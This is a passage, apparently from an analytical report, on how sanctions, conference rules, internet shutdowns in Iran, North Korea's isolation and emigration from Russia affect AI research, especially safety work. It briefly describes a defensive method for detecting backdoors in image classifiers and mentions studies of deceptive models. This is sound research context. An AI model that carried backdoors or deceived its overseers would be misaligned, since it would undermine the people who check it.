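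Reviewers at ICLR do not see authors' names or institutions. Machine Heart explains that authors usually add affiliations only in the final version, and that the organisers noticed the institute on the preprint. Some people online suspected that the authors had hidden it, but omitting it from the anonymous version was normal. A conference that checks affiliations only after review can waste months of authors' and reviewers' time.

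Because the account is second-hand and the institutes' names are similar, the affiliation may have been with AIRI, but the outcome under the SDN rule would be the same. Machine Heart also cites a Russian researcher who said sanctions had affected several Russian teams since NeurIPS 2025. If so, conferences were already turning away Russian work before the handbook dispute, with much less publicity.

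### Visas

Researchers whose papers a conference accepts may still be unable to attend. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that he had never been to NeurIPS, partly because US visas take so much time, and that he did not think any of these conferences was worth the effort. The conference's rule would not stop him from publishing, because his university is not under sanctions. In June 2025 the United States suspended most visas for Iranians, which made attendance harder.

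IEEPA protects ordinary travel arrangements from sanctions much as it protects publications, so the main obstacle to attending a conference is usually the visa. NeurIPS holds its 2026 meeting in Sydney, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris, so Iranians and Russians can seek an Australian or French visa instead of an American one. Moving the meeting does not change the publishing rule, because the NeurIPS foundation remains in California. Roudi would accept moving conferences out of the United States. Other researchers have suggested moving the foundation, which would do more for authors at listed institutes.

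### What exclusion costs

A rejected paper can stay online as a preprint, where anyone can read and cite it. But its authors lose the chance to present it, the conversations that follow a presentation, and the credit for getting into a selective conference. Reuters describes NeurIPS as a place where companies recruit as well as a forum for research. A talk at such a conference is more likely than a preprint alone to lead to a job or a joint project.

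The "cadrille" team at least received reviews before the rejection, while a team that cannot submit gets none. NeurIPS had more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025, so its authors get free expert criticism. A reviewer who knew the work of Heap and colleagues could warn a Russian team that its interpretability scores might be misleading.

Conference reviewing is not always good. The Transmitter reports that submissions to NeurIPS grew from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, and that some of the papers accepted in 2025 cited works that do not exist. An isolated team might get better criticism from one knowledgeable friend than from several overworked reviewers. Exclusion most harms teams that have no such friend and would have met one at the conference.

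### Whether safety research loses more

Neither the Treasury's rules nor the conferences' distinguish between safety and capability papers. "Cadrille" has no obvious connection with alignment, but a study of deceptive models from the same institute would have had the same outcome. OFAC could issue a general licence for reviewing and editing safety research from listed institutes, as it did for publishing from Iran. It would first have to define safety research, which is difficult because many methods serve both safety and capability.

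Rules that treat all AI research the same may still harm safety research more. The "cadrille" team could check its method without reviewers by running the code its system produced and comparing the resulting shapes with the originals. A team that looks for deception and finds none has no such check. If Ding's argument about contact carries over from nuclear weapons to AI, the safety team also loses more when it cannot meet experienced colleagues.

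Conference restrictions also weaken the incentive to study alignment more than the incentive to build better models. Sber will improve GigaChat whether or not its engineers can present their work abroad, because a better model brings in customers and state support. An academic who studies deceptive alignment has no such market and depends more on publications for a career. If the best conferences reject everything from the academic's institute, switching to a subject that domestic employers value becomes more attractive. CAST evidently expected researchers to respond to this kind of career pressure when it stopped counting NeurIPS papers.

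Alignment researchers depend less on conferences than most AI researchers do. They publish much of their work as preprints, on laboratories' websites or in online forums, where nobody checks an author's employer against the SDN list. A researcher at AIRI can post a result there and may get detailed criticism within days. Conference restrictions may do more harm to academics in image recognition or robotics, whose careers depend on a few prestigious conferences.

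Russian institutes were added to the SDN list at different times, and some have not been added at all, so comparing their papers before and after listing could show which effect is stronger. If exclusion harms safety research more, safety papers should fall as a share of all AI papers at the listed institutes compared with the others. Few Russian groups work on safety, so there might be too few papers to settle the question. The comparison would also have to allow for researchers who changed employers when their institute was listed.

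## Closed networks and restricted contact in Iran and North Korea

For much of 2026, a student in Tehran could not download a published paper on sparse autoencoders because the Iranian government had cut the necessary internet connection. US law allowed the student to read the paper, and lifting every foreign sanction would not have restored access. North Korea has kept its people off the open internet for far longer. Most computer users there can reach only a domestic network, and the state lets very few people go beyond it.

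### Iran's shutdowns in 2026

The first shutdown began on 8 January, during nationwide protests. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) used public measurements to reconstruct how the government did it in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*. Traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45. Nearly all of Iran's ordinary internet addresses stayed in the global routing tables, which tell networks elsewhere where to send data, but filters at the edge of the Iranian network blocked the traffic. Filtering also lets a government keep selected users online. At first the authorities also cut the National Information Network, the domestic network that normally keeps Iranian banks and government sites running when the global internet is off.

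Estimates of how long the shutdown lasted range from one week to almost three. Aceto and colleagues put it at about ten days because they stop counting on 18 January, when monitors saw the first signs of recovery. *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026), by the digital-rights group ASL19, uses the same dates. But that early recovery soon faded. Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw almost no traffic from Iran until 21 January. A little returned for about a day, and again on 25 January, before a fuller recovery began on 27 January.

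Counting to that date gives 19 days. In *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), the monitoring project IODA at the Georgia Institute of Technology also counts nearly 20 days of disruption to global internet access, including ten when the domestic network was disrupted too. New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* gives about seven days without explaining the figure. The longer count is more useful for judging the effect on research, though access had only partly returned when that period ended. After 27 January the government allowed only approved services, and traffic stayed at about a quarter of its earlier level.

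The second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and internet traffic fell to well under 1 per cent of its previous level. Cloudflare saw traffic rise again on 26 May, 87 days later. The usual figure of 88 days counts both the first day and the last.

Two days later, connectivity stood at 86 per cent of its old level but traffic at only about 40 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Connectivity measures whether devices can get online, and traffic measures how much data they move, so many people evidently had a connection but could do little with it. On the first day, 91.6 per cent of the web requests that Cloudflare received from Iran came from Tehran, so researchers in Isfahan or Shiraz may have waited longer for access.

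Vesti.az (2026) reported that by September the authorities had restored internet access to its level before the latest restrictions. Access was heavily filtered even before those restrictions, and Iranians still use virtual private networks (VPNs) to get round the filtering. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026), a review of posts on X, records complaints from some Iranians about new disruptions that month but does not measure the disruptions.

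Officials disagree about what to do next. The first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, has called filtering ineffective and a danger to security, but in September lawmakers received a new bill to limit access, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*. At the end of that month, a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink's satellite internet spread widely, the state would have to cut off electricity in a crisis. He apparently assumed that the state would want to disconnect people again.

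### Who stayed connected

Senior officials and other trusted Iranians never lost the global internet, because they have "white" SIM cards that are exempt from most restrictions. In 2026 mobile operators also began to sell a service called Internet Pro to people in approved occupations. Applicants submit a business licence or similar document, and the operator checks that their national ID matches the owner of the SIM card, according to *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026) by Filterwatch, a digital-rights project that follows Iran. Applicants must also accept responsibility for how they use the connection, which the authorities can monitor and trace. Filterwatch regards the service as a prototype for a permanent system in which the public is offline by default.

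*The New Map of Tiered Internet Access in Iran* (Saremifar, 2026) describes separate tiers for journalists, traders, businesses and scientific research. The science ministry said it would connect professors first and other researchers later. According to The Jerusalem Post, deputy science minister Seyed Mehdi Abtahi said the ministry was already connecting professors from a list and would gradually reach all of them, but sites that Iran censors would stay blocked.

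Software developers could qualify too. ABC 17 News quoted an unnamed official as saying that Internet Pro was for professions "such as professors, doctors, journalists, and programmers", and IranWire lists members of the computer industry's trade organisation. None of these descriptions mentions AI laboratories, but a company that builds language models could presumably apply as a software business. One business tier would have suited it well, because it opened tunnelling protocols, which a company can use to link its office securely to servers abroad, rather than unblocking particular websites. Saremifar infers that this tier was meant for uses such as corporate networks and foreign cloud services.

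The offers were uneven. Behrooz Mahmoodi-Bakhtiari, a linguistics professor at the University of Tehran, got none, although some of his colleagues did. He told AFP that he had reliable access only on campus (Gulf News, *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on*). A tech worker in the same story paid about $11 for 50 gigabytes and still could not open YouTube or X without a VPN. The minimum wage is just over $90 a month, so a package like this would be expensive for a low-income student.

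Some academics were online even in January. ASL19 studied 97 verified X accounts based in Iran, and 64 of them kept posting between 8 and 18 January. Most of the 64 belonged to state-affiliated journalists, academics and media organisations. ASL19 drew its sample from a website that tracks accounts with privileged access, so the figures don't measure what share of academics had a connection. The posts mostly supported the official account of the protests, which suggests that the state gave people access because they were useful as spokesmen, not because of their research.

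Iran's universities also have their own gateway, run by the Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences, which set up the country's first international internet connection in the 1990s. The gateway is technically separate from the main state carrier, but Aceto and colleagues note that this has not protected the institute from censorship or monitoring.

### The services researchers lost

During the January shutdown, Iranian academics lost access to their correspondence as well as their reading material. The shutdown "practically halted research activities", Karen Abrinia, the secretary of a faculty association, said in Financial Tribune's *Internet Shutdown Cripples Iranian Universities, Threatening Scientific Progress*. Journals email reviewers' comments with a deadline for revisions, and may reject a paper if its author doesn't reply in time. Abrinia worried that some emails from those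 weeks would never arrive.

GitHub was on the government's list of approved services after the January shutdown, together with Google and ChatGPT. *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* (2026), by the fact-checking site Factnameh, reports that ordinary users lost GitHub in the wartime shutdown, along with Google Search, Wikipedia and Microsoft's services. Google Search was working again by late April, but IODA found that users could still open only what the domestic network carried. A student could presumably have found the title of a foreign paper but not read the paper. The general return of access has probably restored GitHub, since it was available just before the war.

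In May the newspaper Shargh reported that software developers also could not reliably reach AI coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, according to Iran International's *Iran's internet curbs choke AI startup opportunities* (2026). Such assistants might have made up for some of the expertise that isolated teams lack, but most of the best ones run on foreign companies' computers and stop working when the connection fails, whereas an open-weight model on a local machine keeps working.

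Even when Iran's network is open, foreign companies often block users there. *The Right to Science Under Siege* (Jafarbeklou, 2026) includes screenshots of failed attempts from Tehran in December 2025 to reach Google's Gemini and NotebookLM, the publishing tool WordPress, and Docker. Docker distributes packages that contain a program and everything it needs to run, and many researchers use them so that others can repeat an experiment exactly. Jafarbeklou also says GitHub blocks Iranian IP addresses, but gives no screenshot, and the claim is hard to reconcile with GitHub's 2021 announcement that it had a licence to offer its full service in Iran.

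A VPN can hide a user's location, but it doesn't always give them access to a blocked service. Jafarbeklou writes that OpenAI and some Google services don't accept Iranian phone numbers at registration. ChatGPT's place on the Iranian government's approved list was therefore of limited use to most Iranians. Iranian researchers also can't easily pay fees to foreign journals or conferences, because the international payment system SWIFT has cut off Iranian banks.

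### What a narrow connection can carry

During the wartime shutdown, some Iranians bought internet access on the black market. Factnameh found prices as high as $20 a gigabyte, when average salaries were between $200 and $300 a month.

| Download | Approximate size | Cost at $20 a gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| A research paper | 2 megabytes | 4 cents |
| A sparse autoencoder for an 8-billion-parameter model | 1.07 gigabytes | $21 |
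| The 8-billion-parameter model itself | 16 gigabytes | $320 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 gigabytes | $13,420 |

Papers about safety and papers about training are equally small downloads, and only the models are large. Judged by download size, an internet shutdown hurts capability work more, since a team that wants a better model has to download it.

But a team needs to download a model only once. An Iranian developer that had copied a Chinese model by February could have kept adapting it through the spring, as long as it had electricity and machines. Its engineers would not have heard about a fault found in the model in March or a safety test discredited in April. Any safety test that relied on a hosted model to grade the answers would have stopped working. Personal contact suffered even more. A three-month mentoring project with weekly video calls, starting on 1 March, could hardly have taken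 place.

A professor with a connection could read about either safety or capabilities, since the access tiers did not distinguish between them. The tiers may have indirectly favoured capability methods, though, because of who got access and in what order. Companies got access to keep their business going, and they have more commercial reason to look for better training recipes than for tests for deception. Graduate students, who run many of the experiments in academic AI research, had to wait behind their professors. This is an inference from the access rules, because accounts of the shutdown describe who had a connection but not what they read.

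### Safety research at Iranian universities

Iranian academics have contributed to at least one part of the field, the detection of backdoors in image classifiers. A team that included researchers at Sharif University of Technology presented a detection method at NeurIPS in 2024. The method takes pictures that belong to none of the classifier's categories and alters them very slightly to raise the classifier's confidence that they belong to one. Classifiers with a backdoor are easier to fool this way, so a large jump in confidence is a warning sign. The tester doesn't need the original training data or need to know what the backdoor's trigger looks like.

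The paper concerns robustness and security rather than alignment strictly defined, and a language model that hides its aims is a much harder case than an image classifier, but the work does address the worry about backdoors in foreign models. The team needed more than access to papers, because they had to know the existing methods well enough to find their weaknesses. At least one member worked in Japan, so the paper is not evidence that a group can reach this level without foreign contact.

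One paper can't show how common such work is in Iran, or whether any Iranian developer uses it. A better measure of how common it is would be the share of Iranian AI papers on alignment, interpretability or robustness, compared with the share in countries of similar research output. A much lower Iranian share would be evidence of a gap but wouldn't explain it, since Iranian students might lack access to the methods, lack supervisors, or see better prospects in medical imaging. A fall in safety papers after 2026 would be just as ambiguous if other AI papers fell by as much, because missed deadlines could account for both.

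### North Korea's papers and partners

The best count of North Korea's AI research comes from Hyuk Kim in 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*. Kim collected about 800 technical terms from North Korea's national standards for AI vocabulary and from the indexes of AI textbooks. He then searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2017 to 2023 that used them. The search found 161 papers with North Korean authors, out of more than 2.5 million worldwide. This put North Korea 145th of 160 countries, about level with Togo. China ranked first with about 860,000.

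The North Koreans had co-authors at 45 universities and research institutes in at least 12 countries. Chinese researchers co-wrote roughly 70 of the papers, and many of these researchers were at universities in north-east China, near the North Korean border. Most of the work on the North Korean side came from Kim Il Sung University, Kim Chaek University of Technology and the National Academy of Science.

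Kim's count of 161 papers misses some AI research and includes some unrelated work. The database leaves out domestic journals such as *Information Science* and the *Journal of Kim Il Sung University*, which often publish work on AI. The reinforcement-learning battle simulation that 38 North described appeared in *Information Science*, so the count omits the North Korean study with the clearest bearing on alignment. Some search terms, such as principal component analysis, are statistical methods used in many fields, so some of the 161 papers have little to do with AI. Many of the papers with partners outside China were also not directly about AI. Kim also warns that a country's publication count is a poor guide to its technical ability.

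The papers do show how personal contact can work. One from 2017 used a neural network to control the speed of an electric motor for industrial robots. One of its North Korean authors, Ryongho Jon, had taken a doctorate at Northeastern University in China, where another author, Zhanshan Wang, was a professor. Doctoral study is probably the richest source of tacit knowledge, because the student spends years beside experienced people. In this case the knowledge concerned motors, but a student could learn to investigate a deceptive model in the same way if their supervisor worked on that problem.

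The battle simulation paper also cites a Chinese study of air combat, so the researchers evidently had access to at least some foreign work. A database lists a researcher with the same name as the lead author, Ri Jong Hyok, at Kim Il Sung University. According to 38 North, that researcher wrote papers with Chinese scientists between 2018 and 2020, and in 2023 published one on transfer learning, which adapts an existing model to a new task. If this is the same person, he learned at least two capability methods while he had regular contact with colleagues abroad. It is unclear whether he also learned how easily a badly chosen reward can go wrong.

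### Resolution 2321 and students abroad

UN Security Council Resolution 2321, which 38 North describes as a ban on scientific cooperation with North Korea, exempts medical exchanges and lets foreign governments approve projects in most other fields themselves if they notify the UN sanctions committee first. The resolution applies only to people who represent North Korea or have its official sponsorship, but this limit probably makes little difference in practice because almost anyone at a North Korean university fits that description.

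A joint paper does not prove that anyone broke the rules. Kim points out that the 2017 motor study followed a similar 2016 paper by the same researchers, with support from the same Chinese foundations, so they may have finished the later study before the Council adopted the resolution in November 2016.

The medical exemption might offer the easiest legal route for some safety research. Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, has said that North Korean developers are building an AI platform for a new hospital in Pyongyang. A foreign hospital that helped them check whether the platform's diagnoses were reliable could argue that this was a medical exchange. The same testing skills would be useful outside medicine, though a cautious government might object for that reason.

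Kim Kwang Hyok made the remark in an interview with a pro-Pyongyang outlet in Japan. The interview became more widely known in July 2025 because he also said, "We are sending exchange students, interns and researchers to countries including Russia." The Moscow Times took the story from NK News, a specialist outlet that had cited the interview. Kim did not say how many people were being sent or what the students were studying. He also said that UN sanctions treat AI as a core area and significantly hinder cooperation.

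The sanctions may apply to teaching as well as to joint research. Resolution 2270, from earlier in 2016, requires states to prevent specialised training of North Koreans in subjects that could contribute to the nuclear or missile programmes. Its examples include advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences. The host government would have to decide whether this covers a course on language models, which is arguable.

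A North Korean student in Moscow could read papers and copy code from the open web, and could talk to engineers who adapt Chinese models every day. The student would get less help with computing power, because Russia itself has to import advanced chips. What the student learned about safety would depend on the host. An institute that works on "trusted" AI might teach the student to search for backdoors, while a company busy with the values test would teach something else. The student would also have to find a use for the knowledge at home. Kim Kwang Hyok's examples of his country's work are a translation program for mobile phones and the hospital platform, and neither application requires anyone to study deception.

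### How to look for North Korean safety papers

Kim did not sort his 161 papers into safety and capability work. Doing so would require reading them, because a simple keyword search would give misleading results. The 2017 study has "robust" in its title, but the word refers to a motor that keeps a steady speed. Another North Korean paper, which uses a genetic algorithm to arrange the fuel in a nuclear reactor, is about safety in the sense of preventing the fuel rods from overheating.

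Even if a careful reader found no AI safety research among North Korea's 161 papers, that would mean little. If one in every 200 of the 2.5 million papers worldwide dealt with AI safety, and North Korean researchers chose their subjects as everyone else did, the chance that none of the 161 would be about safety is 0.995¹⁶¹, or about 45 per cent. If the true share were one in 50, the chance would be only about 4 per cent, and finding none would be fairly good evidence that North Koreans publish less on AI safety than others do. They could still be doing such work without publishing it, particularly for weapons.

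The domestic journals would be a better place to look, and the most useful search terms might not include "safety" or "alignment". An engineer whose simulated gunner had learned not to fire would probably describe the problem as a badly designed reward, and might have fixed it without reading any alignment research.

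## Researchers who left, stayed or returned

North Korea sends students to Russia, while many of Russia's own researchers have left since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Each researcher who leaves takes some tacit knowledge that they could have taught others at home. But emigrants who keep in touch with former colleagues may become more useful to them, because they can tell them about work in foreign laboratories. The effect on safety research depends on how many people left, who they were and whether they still talk to those who stayed.

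### How many software developers left Russia

The most detailed early count covers programmers rather than scientists. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) used a list of people who had each made at least 100 code contributions to public GitHub projects in 2019 and 2020. An earlier project had worked out where about half of them lived in February 2021. Wachs took some 45,000 whose profiles placed them in Russia, Belarus, Ukraine or ten nearby countries, and checked those profiles again in June and November 2022.

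| Profile in November 2022 | Russia | Belarus | Ten comparison countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists a new country | 11.1% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| Gives no usable location | 13.2% | 8.8% | 2.4% |
| Deleted | 3.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% |

The comparison countries, which include Poland and Serbia, give a rough idea of how many developers would have moved anyway. Russians were about four times as likely as developers there to list a new country. Some of the 13.2 per cent who removed their location or replaced it with something like "the moon" had presumably left, while others may have stayed and worried that a Russian address would put off foreign clients. The same worry could lead someone in Moscow to list a false address abroad, so the 11.1 per cent is not a strict minimum for the share who left.

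Those who left had been more active, with an average of 418 contributions over the two years, compared with 301 for those who stayed. They were also more central in a network Wachs built by linking developers who had worked on the same project, with an average of 3.6 collaborators in Russia, compared with 1.4 for the others.

Centrality matters because a few people often connect groups that wouldn't otherwise know about each other's work. Suppose a laboratory in Moscow and another in Novosibirsk share one colleague. If she leaves and loses touch, neither will hear about the other's failed experiments, and a student at one won't know whom to ask at the other. Wachs tested how much the network depended on such people by removing all the leavers and measuring how far it broke into separate pieces. He then removed the same number of developers at random, 1,000 times. Removing the leavers broke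 up the network much more, by 5.6 standard deviations.

However, the calculation treats emigrants as if they had all stopped working with developers in Russia. Some surely haven't, since a developer in Berlin can keep working on the same project with the same people. The result therefore indicates how much Russian programming would lose if all the emigrants cut their ties. Wachs also did not separate AI specialists from other programmers.

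### Counts of departed scientists

In August 2023, Novaya Gazeta Europe, a newspaper that Russian journalists run from exile, compared archived staff lists from ten leading universities with current ones. It found 8,600 missing names, of which about 2,300 belonged to academics. It then searched social media and scientific websites to see where they had gone, and confirmed that 270 had left Russia, including 75 foreigners. The Russians who left included 27 computer scientists, the closest category to AI in this count.

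The true number must be higher, since the newspaper covered only ten universities and counted only moves it could confirm. It also left out people who had moved abroad but still worked for a Russian university, and those people are particularly likely to pass on what they learn.

The second count, in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains*, used ORCID, an international register where researchers list their jobs. It found that more than 600 people had moved from a Russian job to a foreign one since 2022. Researchers often take up to a year to update their entries, so the newspaper raised the figure to about 1,600. It then added 900 people who had lost a Russian post, listed a new country without an employer, or deleted their Russian jobs.

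The newspaper calls its total of 2,500 conservative and notes that some emigrants may not have updated their entries. Even at the major universities, only 20 to 30 per cent of researchers are on the register. Some of the 900 may never have left Russia, but the people missing from the register probably far outnumber them.

More recent estimates are higher. Orlova (2026), in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*, estimates that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists have left. Orlova considers the loss insignificant for the country as a whole but very noticeable in certain laboratories at top universities, where about 30 per cent of the staff have changed affiliation.

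Lovakov, in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*, inferred that researchers had moved when the country listed most often on their papers changed. Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, reports that this method gave a net loss of about 0.8 per cent of researchers a year in nearly all fields. Russia officially has 338,900 researchers, according to HSE University in Moscow. If that rate applied to all of them, Russia would have lost about 2,700 a year, or 8,100 in three years, which is well within Orlova's range.

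Official migration statistics instead show a small net inflow of people with advanced degrees in 2022 and 2023, but they may not count emigrants who never told the authorities they were leaving.

### Returning emigrants and AIRI's growth

In 2024 several estimates suggested that between 15 and 45 per cent of Russian emigrants had returned. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Kamalov and Sergeeva, 2024) questions these estimates because some of the most striking ones came without a published method and many people who returned soon left again. Kamalov and Sergeeva belong to OutRush, a research group that surveys Russian emigrants. About 80 per cent of its respondents who went back between March and September 2022 had emigrated again by the following summer.

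The highest figure came from a Moscow relocation firm, according to Meduza's *Less sadness, more frustration* (2025). OutRush found that about 8 per cent of emigrants returned between summer 2023 and summer 2024, and a Russian state academy found that 10 per cent of those who had left since the invasion were living in Russia again. These newer figures look much lower, but OutRush's covers only one year. Mironenko, in *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?*, quotes OutRush's estimate that 6 to 8 per cent return each year. At 7 per cent a year, nearly 20 per cent would have returned after three years if none left again. The lower end of the old range is therefore possible, but 45 per cent looks far too high.

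None of these surveys used a random sample, and none reports on AI researchers separately. Around 43 per cent of OutRush's respondents worked in IT, a category that includes web designers as well as people who train language models. A sociologist on the project told Meduza that people in IT or academia tend to settle abroad more easily than others. They may be less likely to return, since about a third of those who went back complained that they couldn't find good jobs abroad.

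The only staffing figure that clearly concerns AI researchers shows growth. AIRI, a Moscow institute now on the US sanctions list, doubled in size in 2024 to more than 200 people, according to its *Annual report*. Its chief executive, Ivan Oseledets, writes that many of them came to Russia from abroad, but doesn't say how many or whether they were returning Russians. Others may have come from Russian universities, and hiring them would not have increased the number of researchers in the country.

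AIRI had 17 papers accepted at NeurIPS that year, out of roughly 4,000. In 2025 it and Sber together published 440 papers, about half of them in leading international journals and conference proceedings (AI Alliance Russia's *Sberbank Summarized the Company’s Research Activities in 2025* (2026)). Yandex Research presented 17 papers at the top conferences in 2024, when its partners included Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, and 15 in 2025, some with co-authors at ETH Zurich and the US company Red Hat. The leading AI groups seem to have fared better during the war than most of Russian science. Across all subjects, conference papers with an author at a Russian institution fell from 35,000 in 2021 to 20,000 in 2022, according to Re: Russia (2024).

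Most of this output is capability research or applied work. AIRI lists 31 research group leaders, working on subjects from robotics and video generation to drug discovery. Only one group, Oleg Rogov's Reliable and Secure Intelligent Systems, has a name that clearly suggests safety or security. Names are a crude guide, and other groups may do some safety work, but the field is so small at AIRI that it could disappear without visibly changing the institute's paper count.

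### AI researchers who moved abroad

Mikhail Burtsev, an AI researcher who had signed a letter against the war in Ukraine, left Russia in September 2022. He took one of ten three-year posts that the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences had created for scientists from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus (Laurent, 2024, *Brain Drain From Putin's Russia Is Far From Over*). His best-known work, on giving language models a longer memory, is capabilities research, so he is an example of AI emigration in general rather than of alignment or interpretability researchers leaving.

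Burtsev kept working with researchers in Russia after he left. In 2024 he and colleagues at AIRI and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology published BABILong, a test of how well language models find and use facts scattered through very long texts. The collaboration shows that a researcher who leaves can still work with people at home, at least on a subject that Russian institutes want to pursue.

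When Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business in 2024, about 1,300 employees in countries such as Finland and Serbia stayed with a separate company focused on AI, while some 26,000 remained with the Russian firm. Arkady Volozh, a co-founder of Yandex, told reporters that he had helped thousands of engineers leave Russia.

At least one prominent interpretability researcher, Elena Voita, left Russia before the invasion. She worked at Yandex, earned a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh and then joined Meta's AI laboratory. In 2019 she and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which other words it draws on when processing a given word. They found that a few heads had recognisable functions, such as following grammatical links, and that removing most of the others did little harm to the translations.

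Voita also taught language processing at Yandex's School of Data Analysis from 2018. By her own account, she moved to its Israeli branch in 2022. She has put a version of the course online for free, so students in Moscow can still learn from it, but they can't easily ask her questions in person.

Neither Burtsev nor Voita can be treated as a typical emigrant, and nobody appears to have counted the alignment or interpretability researchers who left Russia. Counting them would be difficult because many people who could do this work have published in fields such as machine translation or computer security.

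### Contact with foreigners from inside Russia

Contact between emigrants and their former colleagues also depends on what those still in Russia dare to do. In 2023, Russian authorities began collecting personal information about scholars with foreign contacts, according to The Moscow Times (2024), which cited investigative media. A June 2025 law goes further, requiring FSB approval before foreigners can take part in certain kinds of scientific and technical work. Orlova counts at least 40 scientists in detention, 14 of them on treason charges.

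Contact with countries friendly to Russia can also be dangerous. Investigators accused the physicist Dmitry Kolker of revealing state secrets to China. He was terminally ill and died on the second day of his detention. Safety methods could plausibly reach Russia through Chinese colleagues, but this case may make some Russians hesitate to talk with them.

But officials also encourage this route. By 2026 Chinese researchers had co-authored 22 per cent of Russia's joint publications, more than researchers from any other country, and about 22,000 Russian students were in China. Most researchers who work with Chinese colleagues are evidently not arrested for it.

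Scientists who stayed in Russia disagree about the risk of contact with foreigners. Starost (2026) interviewed five researchers for *Their Minds Only Work Backward in Time*. One, a mathematics professor who uses the name Andrei, had recently returned from an international conference. He knew of nobody without access to secrets who had gone to prison for treason simply for talking to foreigners, and he thinks funding cuts do more harm than the FSB. The sociologist Dmitry Dubrovsky replied that researchers can't know what counts as secret, since the court relies on an expert whom the FSB has cleared. He added that officials had usually approved the trips and contacts in advance.

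An interpretability researcher at a university may face little real danger, yet could still decline a video call because a vague rule carries a very long prison sentence. This effect would be strongest for work on AI systems in weapons or power stations, where secrecy and safety both matter most.

Russia also bans dealings with organisations that it calls "undesirable". By May 2026 the list included at least 18 Western universities, alliances and academic programmes, among them Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. Orlova explains that people can be fined for sharing such an organisation's links or content, and imprisoned for up to five years for working for it or giving it money.

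The ban applies to every subject, but Berkeley and Stanford are unusually important for safety research. Berkeley has one of the best-known academic alignment groups, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and one of the three people who tested how reliably sparse-autoencoder features respond was at Stanford. A Moscow lecturer who posted a link to a Berkeley group's web page could in principle be fined, though it is unclear whether prosecutors would pursue a case over a technical page. Reading the page still seems much safer than taking a job at Berkeley.

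Orlova cites an estimate from the Russian Academy of Sciences that Russia lost access to 97.5 per cent of the world's subscription-based scientific publications. This is less of a problem in AI than it must be in chemistry, because AI researchers put most of their important papers online for free.

### Iran's longer history of emigration

Iranian academics have been emigrating in large numbers since the 1979 revolution. The new government closed the universities in 1980, dismissed many of their staff and took about three years to reopen them. Pooya Azadi and colleagues at Stanford estimated in 2020 that the number of Iranian-born people living abroad had grown from about half a million before the revolution to 3.1 million. That figure includes all emigrants, but graduates of the best universities have long been prominent among them. The mathematician Maryam Mirzakhani earned her first degree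 at Sharif University of Technology and her doctorate at Harvard, and won the Fields Medal in 2014 as a professor at Stanford.

The Russian wave was sudden and included many established scientists who ran laboratories and supervised students. Iran has tended to lose people just after their first or second degree, before they have learned to run a research project. That harms a university less at the time but more a decade later, when it has to fill its professorships. After more than forty years of emigration, however, Iranian-born professors at universities all over the world know which Tehran departments produce good students.

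The backdoor-detection paper from Sharif is one example of how this can work. One of its authors, Mohammad Hossein Rohban, did postdoctoral research in the United States and then returned to teach at Sharif. Another, Mohammad Sabokrou, kept collaborating after he moved from Tehran to an institute in Okinawa. The first author, Hossein Mirzaei, went to work abroad soon after the paper, and by 2025 he was publishing with a professor at EPFL in Switzerland.

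This team may be unusually well connected for Iran, but its paper is a clear case of emigration and return helping a safety-related project at home. Russian science had similar links abroad before the war. Only 5.2 per cent of researchers who had published from Russia moved between countries between 1996 and 2020, but they accounted for a substantial share of citations (Subbotin and Aref, *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia*, 2020). One exile told Novaya Gazeta Europe that some scientists had lived and worked in two countries, and that rebuilding the trust this required would take another 20 years.

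### Whether departures hurt safety research more

A small field can lose its teachers by bad luck. To use invented numbers, suppose a country has 1,000 capability researchers, 100 of whom can train others, and 10 safety researchers, two of whom can. Each person has an independent one-in-five chance of leaving. On average, each field would lose a fifth of its researchers. But the chance that safety research loses at least half its teachers is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, while for capability research it is practically zero. The chance that both safety teachers leave, with nobody left to train the others, is 4 per cent.

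If half of those who leave keep teaching students in their home country by video, each teacher has only a one-in-ten chance of being lost to the field. The 36 per cent figure falls to 19 per cent, and the 4 per cent figure to 1 per cent. In this example, contact after departure matters about as much as the departures themselves.

In practice, departures are not independent, which probably increases the risk to a small field. If the two teachers are close colleagues who would only leave together, the chance of losing both rises from 4 to 20 per cent. Wachs found that 11.5 per cent of the Russian developers who left went to a country where they already had a collaborator, compared with the 0.4 per cent expected if they had chosen destinations at random.

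Wachs's data also suggest that safety researchers might be more likely to leave. In his network, 43 per cent of leavers had worked with developers in other countries, compared with 24 per cent of those who stayed. If these shares hold for everyone in the two groups, about 21 per cent of developers with foreign ties left and about 10 per cent of those without. Most experienced alignment researchers live outside Russia, so a Russian who is good at this work is likely to have foreign ties. This is an inference from data on programmers, and it would apply equally to capability researchers with foreign ties.

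The evidence is weakest on how much knowledge comes back. Kamalov and Sergeeva report that at least 14 per cent of emigrants regularly commute to Russia and around 15 per cent still work for Russian organisations. Those people have daily reasons to share what they know. Wachs is more pessimistic, arguing that people who flee war or crisis do less for their home country than people who leave for a better job, because knowledge spreads best through people who belong to both places.

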